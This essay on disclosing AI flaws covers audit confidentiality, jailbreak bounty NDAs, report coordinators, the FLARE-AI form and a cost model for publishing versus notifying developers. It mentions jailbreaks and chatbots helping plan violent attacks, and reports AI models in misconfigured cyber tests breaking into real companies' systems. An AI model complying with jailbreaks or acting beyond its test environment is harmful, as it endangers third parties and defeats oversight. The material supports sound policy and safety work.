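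Developers have good reasons to ask for some confidentiality. An auditor may see training methods that would be valuable to competitors, or details that would help an attacker. A developer may also fear that documents it shares with an auditor will be used in a lawsuit, or that the findings will embarrass it. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, because the public learns little from an auditor who can report only good news. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. A developer can get all three benefits without sharing the auditor's report with anyone else.

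Auditors also disclose confidential information, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's API gives the developer the test prompts in readable form, as MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. A contracted auditor often works through an account the developer knows, so a second account does not solve this. In August a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined published a method called double-blind evaluation, meant to protect both the evaluator's prompts and the developer's model. The team tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google. Earlier trials of OpenMined's software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only small systems not in commercial service, according to Brundage and colleagues.

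### Correction, redaction, delay and veto

"The developer may review the report" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in what they do to the evidence:

| Developer's power | Legitimate use | What readers may lose |
|---|---|---|
| To comment on the draft | Correcting factual errors | Nothing, if the auditor decides what to change |
| To redact defined kinds of detail | Protecting trade secrets and dangerous instructions | Some detail, but not the conclusion |
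| To delay publication | Gaining time for a repair | The chance to test the version the auditor used |
| To withhold consent | None that a redaction or a short delay would not serve | The whole finding |

Comments from the developer can make a report more accurate. A developer reading a draft can catch, in a few days, mistakes like the DEF CON team's wrong assumption about OLMo's safety filter. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions.

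Redaction needs tighter limits. If an auditor finds that a monitor missed four of ten attacks, the developer may reasonably ask the auditor to remove the description of those attacks. But if the developer can also remove the number, readers learn only that a test took place. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and would tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also want detailed public reports at least quarterly and a follow-up from the developer listing the recommendations it will adopt.

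The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes maximum transparency by default and, where feasible, enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation. It makes an exception for sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and insights into jailbreaks, according to a summary by UK AISI. Under this approach, evaluators would withhold a detail because it is dangerous, not because the developer wants it withheld.

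With a hosted model, letting the developer delay a report can have some of the same effects as letting it veto the report. If a contract lets the developer postpone a report until it has finished a repair, readers will receive the finding only when they can no longer check it. A fixed deadline limits the damage. So does a right to publish the test date, the model version and the type of flaw immediately, and the details later.

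### AEF-1 and the 2026 auditing proposal

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, published its first standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set out its conditions for a credible evaluation:

- technical access that includes at least open-ended queries and ideally the model's internal workings
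- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- the evaluator's own control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also requires that payment not depend on the results and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

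The last of the four conditions, control over how results appear, matters most for disclosure, but it is of little use if the contract lets the developer block publication. An auditor should therefore settle the right to publish before the work begins, because the developer has far more reason to refuse once the auditor has found something serious.

Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 assumes evaluators already have adequate access, and that most of the organisations that drafted such standards have the equipment to meet them. They examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa and three joint tests by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers or model access never achieved more than partial independence. For example, in a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test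 data into Kiswahili. The tests ran on the lead institute's platform, and the public record does not show that the Kenyan researchers had a right to rerun them. Evaluators in this position can report a flaw but cannot later check whether the developer's repair works.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is more ambitious. Its lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and many of his co-authors work for evaluators. The proposal calls for auditors to examine a company's safety practices as a whole, with secure access to non-public information, and to rate how much confidence each audit deserves using four AI Assurance Levels. The first level matches the best current practice. An audit at the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

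Several of these recommendations apply directly to silent patches. Each audit finding should list the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and its safety settings, and should lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. The developer should warn the auditor of upcoming changes, and automated monitoring should detect others. A developer could still patch a model quietly, but the certificate would no longer cover the patched model. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If every small update suspended a certificate, auditors would have time for little besides reviewing updates. If only large updates did, a narrow filter that hid a flaw might not trigger a suspension.

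When a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may. The full report should go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This protects secrets, but outsiders have to rely on the auditor's honesty.

An auditor may find it harder to be honest when the company it audits chooses and pays it. Even if the fee is the same for a good or bad result, the auditor may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose collapse exposed failures by its auditors, as a warning about audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to its independence. Because there are so few leading AI developers, one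 of them could easily supply a larger share of an AI auditor's fees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) examines one way to separate payment from evaluation, which is to collect the money in a fund and distribute it among qualified evaluators. This conflict of interest will soon affect more companies, since Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year.

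### Gender Shades and the second audit

Auditors who sign no confidentiality terms can publish what they like, and one of the best-known audits in AI worked this way. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The services misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

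The researchers sent the companies their results before publication. This was advance notice without a veto, and the companies' names appeared in the paper. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini described the procedure in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and compared it to coordinated disclosure in software security. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini then tested these versions on the same photographs, along with services from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

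| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that the first audit named had improved greatly, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, performed about as badly as those three once had. This is good evidence that the audit prompted repairs. But the three companies received both private notice and publicity, so we can't tell which of these prompted the repairs. Amazon and Kairos may also have improved from a worse start, since there are no earlier figures for them.

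IBM's figures also show why someone other than the developer should test a repair. IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, measured on its own similar set of photographs, but the second audit found 17 per cent. Because the tests differed, IBM's number may have been honest, but a customer who relied on it would have expected a much better product. The second audit reused the first audit's photographs instead of testing on held-out faces, so it could not rule out that a company had tuned its service to those photographs.

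### Bounties that outlast the repair

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The company then grades the submission against criteria that the researcher cannot see.

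The terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, as quoted in August 2026, set no end date for confidentiality. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A developer that silently patches a flaw during a 90-day embargo knows that the finder will eventually describe it, but under these terms the one outsider who knows about the flaw may never be free to mention it.

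Parts of a report can still be dangerous after the developer repairs the flaw. A narrow patch may leave close variants of the same attack working, as Dropbox's engineers found with ChatGPT's filter, and instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the model stops giving them. These risks justify withholding the prompts and the harmful answers, perhaps permanently, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to block it.

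Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose almost the same limit. They would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow the researcher to describe the work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They would also let researchers report a flaw to governments and to other developers whose models share it. The current terms don't make clear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another.

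A participant whose submission the company rejects gets no reward and has no recourse, but still can't speak. This weakens the defense a company might offer, that it pays for the silence and nobody has to take the money. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some skilled testers say in online discussions that the NDA puts them off, so developers may receive fewer reports because of the terms. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

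Anthropic has shown that it can accept reports on other terms. After the Fable 5 dispute it opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks:

| | Weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's cyber channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | A possible bounty | None |
| NDA | Required | Not required |
| Publication after a fix | Only with the company's consent | Yes, with the timing coordinated with Anthropic |
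| Warning other developers | Unclear | Allowed |

The cyber channel covered only jailbreaks of Fable 5 when Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it in August. They attribute the contrast to the government's order, which had given Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. The kind of hazard may also explain part of the contrast. Software companies can repair the vulnerabilities that a cyber jailbreak reveals, but no comparable repair can protect people from a published recipe. That would justify stricter rules for disclosing recipes, but not for disclosing that a safeguard failed.

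### Jailbreaks outside the rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's content from their vulnerability programmes. The boundaries can be hard to follow. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that Google's reward programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google distinguishes.

When a disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, people who report them can also lose legal protection. Developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers, so testing for a jailbreak may break the rules. Companies usually limit their safe harbour, a promise not to penalise good-faith researchers, to flaws that the programme accepts, so it may not cover someone who reports a jailbreak. That person then risks a ban or a legal threat for sending a report that the company could use.

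Banning a finder's account also prevents them from gathering evidence, because they cannot repeat the test after a patch. Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. These would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, so they would not excuse real attacks. Safe harbours should cover behavioural flaws as well as security vulnerabilities, since a tester often can't tell which kind a model has before testing it.

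Established organizations face these problems too. Gleave's FAR.AI has personal contacts at many developers. In its experience, the developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

Fear of lawsuits may also keep developers silent. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the documents could later help someone prove negligence. But ignoring reports is not a safe way to avoid liability, because the finder's dated copy may show that the company was warned.

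### What a coordinator adds

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the company that hears about it has little obligation to warn its competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations. Many researchers will stop after the first form or post the jailbreak on social media.

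A coordinator such as CERT/CC takes one report, works out who is affected, sends it to all of them and arranges a common publication date. It also keeps its own record of what the finder sent and when each developer received it, which remains even if a developer patches its model and says nothing. Like Project Zero's early notices, this record does not prove that the flaw was real. The evidence would be much better if the coordinator reproduced the flaw, or asked a specialist to do so, before passing on the report.

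Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a coordinator dedicated to AI that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify the affected developers and governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a developer-financed fund, and release figures on how often each model failed and how long repairs took. These figures would show if a developer was habitually slow to repair flaws or its repairs kept failing, even if every prompt stayed secret.

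The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange information about jailbreaks. Such sharing can speed up repairs but gives the public no record, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

Coordination also has drawbacks. A body that stores working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an attractive target for spies and criminals, and each extra recipient might leak a report. A common publication date also makes everyone wait for the slowest developer. The wait could be short for hosted models, but if one company needs months, the coordinator should set a deadline rather than let that company delay everyone.

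Public registers of incidents offer a simpler kind of outside record. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), records that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests between April and July 2026. Anthropic can't delete the entry, but AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the register's information as its official view. A register that draws on public announcements also can't list incidents that companies haven't disclosed.

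### FLARE-AI

On 1 July 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a form meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. Of the twelve existing systems they had compared, only three let reporters remain anonymous, while nine allow public disclosure and eight share reports with other organisations. The number of fields ranges from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the one from MITRE, a US non-profit that also works on software vulnerabilities. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and even more didn't know about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

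The nine systems that allow disclosure include general vulnerability programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. The lasting NDAs apply to the weapons bounties, so what a finder may publish can depend on which of a company's forms they use. A finder should read the terms before sending anything, because it is much harder to regain the right to publish afterwards.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted every detail, so FLARE-AI adapts to each case:

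1. The reporter answers a few questions about the kind of problem. The system accepts any flaw or incident, so the reporter need not decide whether it counts as a "vulnerability".
2. The form then shows only the relevant fields. Six are compulsory, and a full report can have up to thirty.
3. The system suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the affected developers, a coordinator and an incident database, and the reporter chooses among them.
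4. The reporter downloads the report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and can send it without FLARE-AI storing a copy.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the demonstration version of FLARE-AI delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the others, it produces a list of recipients and a file, which the reporter has to send. The reporter doesn't have to write the same report several times, but the system doesn't yet guarantee that anyone receives it.

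Even if the form delivered every report, helping to design it does not commit a developer to act on the reports it receives, and each recipient has its own rules about sharing. A finder who wants to observe an embargo should initially deselect public incident databases, because one of them may publish the flaw before the developer reads the report. According to Longpre and colleagues' comparison, FLARE-AI has no public disclosure route of its own, so the finder has to return to a database or publish elsewhere when the embargo ends.

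### Irregular and the four labs

In 2026 one testing company's mistake affected four developers, and the public learned of it in pieces. Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the United States, runs cybersecurity tests for leading AI labs. The models had instructions to break into systems built for the tests, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the live internet, and they broke into real companies. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, traces most of what followed:

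- On 23 July Anthropic suspended its evaluations and began to review old ones, according to Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*. OpenAI had just disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.
- On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the companies its models had entered. It went public on 30 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
- On 5 August Meta confirmed that its model had also hacked another company, and blamed Irregular's misconfiguration in a statement quoted by Willison.
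- By 7 August OpenAI had also attributed incidents to the faulty set-up. Irregular said that there were no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), but would not reveal whether the problem had affected other labs.
- On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then acknowledged that all four companies' breaches were part of one issue, and that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

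Google's confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic's. Anthropic had published its account only a week after suspending its tests. Other companies may reasonably have needed longer to search their records and find the victims, who might not know anything had happened. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered told Anthropic they had not detected the intrusion, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

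Embargoes are usually meant to keep outsiders from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed, which was hardly a concern here. News coverage of Irregular's faulty test environment would not have helped an outsider attack anyone, and by Irregular's account the problem was no longer open on 7 August. Silence after that date mainly affected what the public believed. The announcements looked like separate breakouts by different companies' models, whereas Constantin argues that they were substantially one problem at one supplier. A government that believed the breakouts were separate might tighten the rules for models and overlook the companies that test them. The common cause changes what needs repair, but it does not excuse the models, which still attacked real systems.

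Only Irregular could have seen the whole pattern early, and it left the announcements to its clients. A testing company has a commercial reason for discretion, since a lab may not hire a tester that exposes it. Brundage and colleagues worry about this pressure, but Irregular also had a second reason to say little, because its own mistake was at issue. Contracts could prevent a repeat by requiring a tester that finds one fault affecting several clients to tell them all at once and to publish a notice by a fixed date, without naming the clients. Such a notice on 7 August could have given the correct number of labs six weeks before Google confirmed that it was the fourth.

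## The argument for publishing without advance notice

Some people who find a flaw in an AI model publish it without first giving the developer time to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers post their findings on X because bounty programmes could silence them indefinitely. The arguments for publishing first are that readers can test the model while it still fails, users hear the warning sooner, and the developer comes under pressure to act. In a given case, one of these arguments may be strong and the others weak.

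### Losing the proof

The first argument applies mainly to hosted models, because the provider can replace the only copy:

1. A developer that hears about a flaw early can remove it before anyone else has tested the model.
2. Readers can't go back to the old version.
3. The developer can then call the finding outdated or unrepeatable, and readers can't tell whether it is right.

Therefore the finder should publish while the model still fails.

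Developers do respond to published findings by saying that their models have since changed. In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave usable help about 75 per cent of the time. Google and OpenAI responded that they had introduced new models since the tests. That was relevant, but a newer model isn't necessarily safer, and only a new test could show whether it was. Publishing without notice would not have ruled out this reply, because developers replace their models anyway. Publishing sooner after the tests would have helped more.

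Google gave a different answer in January 2026, when the Guardian reported that the AI-written summaries above its search results contained misleading health information. Google told the newspaper that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. Tom's Guide then repeated two of the searches for its article *'We work to make broad improvements'*. A question about liver blood tests no longer produced a summary. The Guardian had found a summary that listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer, but the summary Tom's Guide saw distinguished between the two. By then, a reader could not have checked either of the Guardian's examples by running the search.

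The best reply to this argument is that a finder who keeps good records doesn't need the live model to prove the flaw existed. Complete transcripts, with the number of attempts and a second tester's results, would have resolved the complaint about incomplete screenshots, but not Google and OpenAI's reply about new models, because proof that an old version failed doesn't show whether its successor does. To show that, the finder has to test again just before publishing.

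Publishing first also leaves only a short time to test the flaw, because a developer can patch a model as quickly after reading an article as after reading an email. Before the patch, many other people can run their own tests and save the results, which is valuable if the flaw is easy to reproduce. If it appears in one answer out of fifty, most of them will see nothing wrong, and some will conclude that the finder made it up.

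### Warning the public

The second argument would hold even if every finder kept perfect records:

1. The product is harming people now.
2. People who know about the flaw can protect themselves.
3. They won't know until someone publishes it.

Therefore each day of an embargo harms people whom a warning would have protected.

The argument for publishing without advance notice applies well to health advice. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day (Gizmodo, *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). At that volume, even a rare error could reach many people during a 60-day embargo.

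One of the Google summaries advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK told the Guardian that this was completely wrong and could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Google disagreed and told Tom's Guide that the right diet depends on the patient and that the summary went into more detail about types of fat. A patient who read about the dispute could ask a doctor before it was resolved.

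The second premise is weaker. Google places its summaries above the search results whether or not people want them, so a warned user can ignore them but can't easily avoid seeing them. A comparison of products gives people more to act on, since a parent can use it to choose a chatbot. In the tests of violent requests, Claude discouraged the user 76 per cent of the time, while Meta AI assisted in 97 per cent of its responses and Perplexity in all of them.

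The main objection is that publicity may also help people misuse chatbots. Someone planning an attack could learn which chatbot to use from the same figures that help a parent, even if the article contained no prompts. The figures probably add little in this case, because the chatbots helped without any special trick and an attacker could discover that in minutes. A working jailbreak is more worrying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. The objection barely applies to publishing a chatbot's mistake about diet, because nobody can use that mistake as a weapon.

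### Putting pressure on the developer

The third argument is about how developers behave:

1. A repair costs the developer time and money, while most of the harm falls on other people.
2. A developer can ignore a private report at little cost.
3. Publicity makes inaction more expensive, because customers, politicians and regulators learn of the flaw.

Therefore publishing a flaw gets it repaired sooner.

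There is good evidence that many companies are poorly prepared to receive private reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36 per cent) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27 per cent of cases and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in 17 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Yet most of the public incidents reviewed in the study concerned harmful content, the kind of problem these policies often exclude. The sample includes data-science firms and makers of small applications, and the companies that build the models usually had clearer rules.

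Fear of lawsuits may be another reason developers stay silent. An article on The ALI Adviser, a site about law reform, argues that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the same fear may lead developers to leave outside reports unacknowledged. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, though the company later withdrew its support. The claim is plausible but so far rests on reasoning about motives. Wanting less liability doesn't show that a developer ignores reports to avoid it, and an overworked safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

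The third premise has better evidence, though it comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, a repair that took 50 days on average without disclosure would take about 20 with it.

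The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately reported vulnerabilities sooner than public ones. The post suggested that finders tended to report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that patches took 35 per cent longer after a private report than after public disclosure, or 63 per cent longer in a revised model.

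The 35 per cent figure appears to rest on a misreading. The model estimates how likely a patch is to arrive at each moment, so a positive coefficient means a faster repair, and the average effect of private reporting was positive. For a vulnerability of average severity, the coefficients imply that private reports brought faster patches in 2001 and 2002 but slower ones in 2003. The blogger called the model's general quality "very poor". The reanalysis therefore doesn't confirm that publicity speeds up repairs, and it is too weak to refute the original study.

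Recent AI cases are also mixed. Microsoft didn't fix the logging fault in Copilot for a year after a public demonstration, then fixed it within six weeks of a private report. Google acted much faster on its health summaries, removing the summaries for two questions about liver tests soon after the Guardian's investigation. But slightly reworded versions of the questions could still produce summaries, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Publicity may lead a developer to fix the published examples quickly but leave the rest of the flaw in place.

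Meta's case suggests that a developer may act once it knows a report is coming, before anything appears in print. In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Reuters that it had removed those passages after receiving the agency's questions earlier that month, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Senator Edward Markey, however, later wrote to Meta that it had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public.

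The best reply to the argument that publication puts pressure on developers is that a credible threat to publish can have much of the same effect. A private report with a fixed publication date gives the developer a reason to act and a chance to do so before the flaw is public. This reply fails when the developer has no working channel for reports, when it doubts that the finder will publish, or when the finder has signed away the right to publish.

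### Comparing the costs

Economists have modelled the choice between publishing and waiting. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* considers a public body that decides how long a vendor should have before publication, knowing that its decision affects how quickly and how well the vendor builds the patch. A finder can make a much simpler comparison with six quantities:

- h, the harm the flaw does each day while it remains secret and unrepaired
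- a, the added harm each day from people who learn to misuse the flaw
- w, the harm that warned users avoid each day
- f1, the number of days to repair if the finder publishes now
- f2, the number of days to repair if the finder tells only the developer
- L, the value of the proof lost when the developer changes the model before publication

The two costs are then:

Publishing now = (h + a − w) × f1

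Notice first = h × f2 + L

All the harms must be in the same unit. This is hardest for L, the later harm that results if people don't believe the finding and, for example, a regulator drops the matter or the developer leaves part of the flaw unrepaired.

The numbers below are invented, but the repair times of 4 and 10 days match the 2.5-to-1 ratio that Arora and colleagues found for ordinary software.

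| | Universal jailbreak | Harmful health advice |
|---|---|---|
| h, daily harm | 10 | 100 |
| a, added misuse | 40 | 0 |
| w, harm avoided by warned users | 0 | 60 |
| f1, days to repair after publication | 4 | 4 |
| f2, days to repair after notice | 10 | 10 |
| L, value of lost proof | 20 | 50 |
| **Cost of publishing now** | (10 + 40 − 0) × 4 = **200** | (100 + 0 − 60) × 4 = **160** |
| **Cost of notice first** | 10 × 10 + 20 = **120** | 100 × 10 + 50 = **1,050** |

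With these numbers, the finder should tell the developer about the jailbreak before publishing it, but publish the health finding at once. The jailbreak result is fairly easy to reverse. If attackers already share the technique, they learn less from publication, and publishing at once becomes the better choice when *a* falls below 20. It is also better if the developer would take more than 18 days to act on a private report but still only 4 after publication. A company that answers reports with an automated email could well take more than 18 days.

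The result for health advice is more robust. Even if publicity did nothing to speed up the repair, publishing would lead to 40 × 10 = 400 units of harm, well under half the harm from waiting. Giving notice would lead to less harm if the developer would fix the flaw within about a day of a private call. Notice could also be the better choice if the public warning did more harm than good by scaring people away from sound advice as well as bad. If the repair took 10 days either way, this would happen once the warning caused more than 5 units of harm a day.

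Lost proof (L) has little effect on the comparison. Setting L to zero changes neither result, and in the jailbreak example L would have to exceed 100, five times the assumed value, before publishing became the better choice. A finder who keeps good records reduces L further. The speed of the repair and the added misuse usually matter more, so a finder should put more effort into estimating those.

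The comparison leaves out two risks. If the finder is wrong, an immediate warning harms the developer and misleads users. The formula for notice also assumes that publishing after the repair does no damage, but attackers could use the published method to find what a narrow patch missed.

### Compromises

A finder can send the developer the full report on the day of publication. The developer gets no head start, but its engineers have the exact inputs and don't have to reconstruct them from a news story. When the flaw is harmful health advice, same-day notice keeps almost all the benefit of an early warning. It would be reckless for a complete, working jailbreak, because attackers would get the instructions at the same time as the developer.

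A very short embargo of a few days or weeks limits the damage if the developer does nothing. Take the jailbreak example with a 14-day deadline. If the developer repairs the flaw on day 10, the cost is 120, as before. If it ignores the report, the flaw does 14 × 10 = 140 units of harm during the embargo and another 200 after publication, for a total of 340. No proof is lost in that case, because the model still fails when the finder publishes. Waiting is then the better bet only if the chance that the developer acts, p, satisfies:

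120p + 340(1 − p) < 200

This holds when p is above about 64 per cent. A finder might reasonably expect a value that high from a company with a record of prompt repairs, but not from one that has never replied. Shortening the embargo does little to protect the proof, though, because a developer can add a filter within hours of reading the report.

The finder can also announce that a report exists without giving details, as Project Zero does for ordinary software. The announcement makes the report harder to ignore, and other researchers can begin monitoring the model before it changes. It warns users only if it also identifies the kind of harm. For example, a patient who learns of a flaw in a chatbot's advice on medicines has a reason to double-check a dose. But anyone can make such an announcement, so a company could face a series of alarming notices about flaws that don't exist.

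Publishing the finding without the method is often the most useful compromise for a jailbreak. The finder gives the developer the complete technique and tells the public which model failed, when, and what kind of request it answered. If this reduces the added misuse in the example from 40 to 5, the loss from publishing is (10 + 5) × 4 = 60. Readers can't check a technique they haven't seen, and adding the full value of that lost proof raises the loss to 80. Both are below the 120 for giving notice first.

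That advantage depends on how much the announcement itself helps attackers. Knowing that a universal jailbreak exists may encourage others to look for one, and skilled teams have found them within hours. If the added misuse fell to 15 instead of 5, the advantage would disappear. Readers also have to trust the finder for longer, although a timestamped hash of the full record prevents finders from changing their account later.

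### Asking for comment

Journalists usually send a company their main findings before publication, ask for a reply by a deadline and print the answer. They do this mainly to catch mistakes and let the company answer the criticism. The developer does hear first, but unlike in a software security embargo, the journalist chooses the publication date and doesn't wait for a repair. In the Meta case, Reuters sent its questions in early August and published on 14 August.

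A request for comment can strengthen a finding. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, used Google Lens to search for images from misleading videos. For at least ten of the clips, Google's AI summary failed to recognise inauthentic content or made false claims about the images. The summaries changed with every search, so Full Fact often couldn't get the same result twice. But Google told the fact-checkers that it could reproduce some of the errors, according to Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*. Sceptical readers would find that admission more convincing than Full Fact's screenshots. Google also made a useful correction by attributing the errors to the visual search results rather than the summaries.

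A request for comment also gives the company time to remove the evidence. Meta confirmed that its chatbot rules were authentic but refused to provide the revised version, so outsiders couldn't compare the two. It left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged. Reuters lost nothing by asking, because it already had the document. A reporter who has only a chatbot's answers is at greater risk of losing evidence and should finish the tests and save the results before contacting the company.

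A reporter asking for comment can also ask whether the company can reproduce the failure, which version was live on the day of the test, and whether it has changed anything since. The company may decline to answer. Google, for example, told the Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals from its search results. So the reporter should repeat the tests on the day of publication, using some prompts that the company hasn't seen, and print both sets of results. If the model failed on Monday and stopped failing on Thursday, a day after the company received the questions, readers should hear about the change as well as the flaw.
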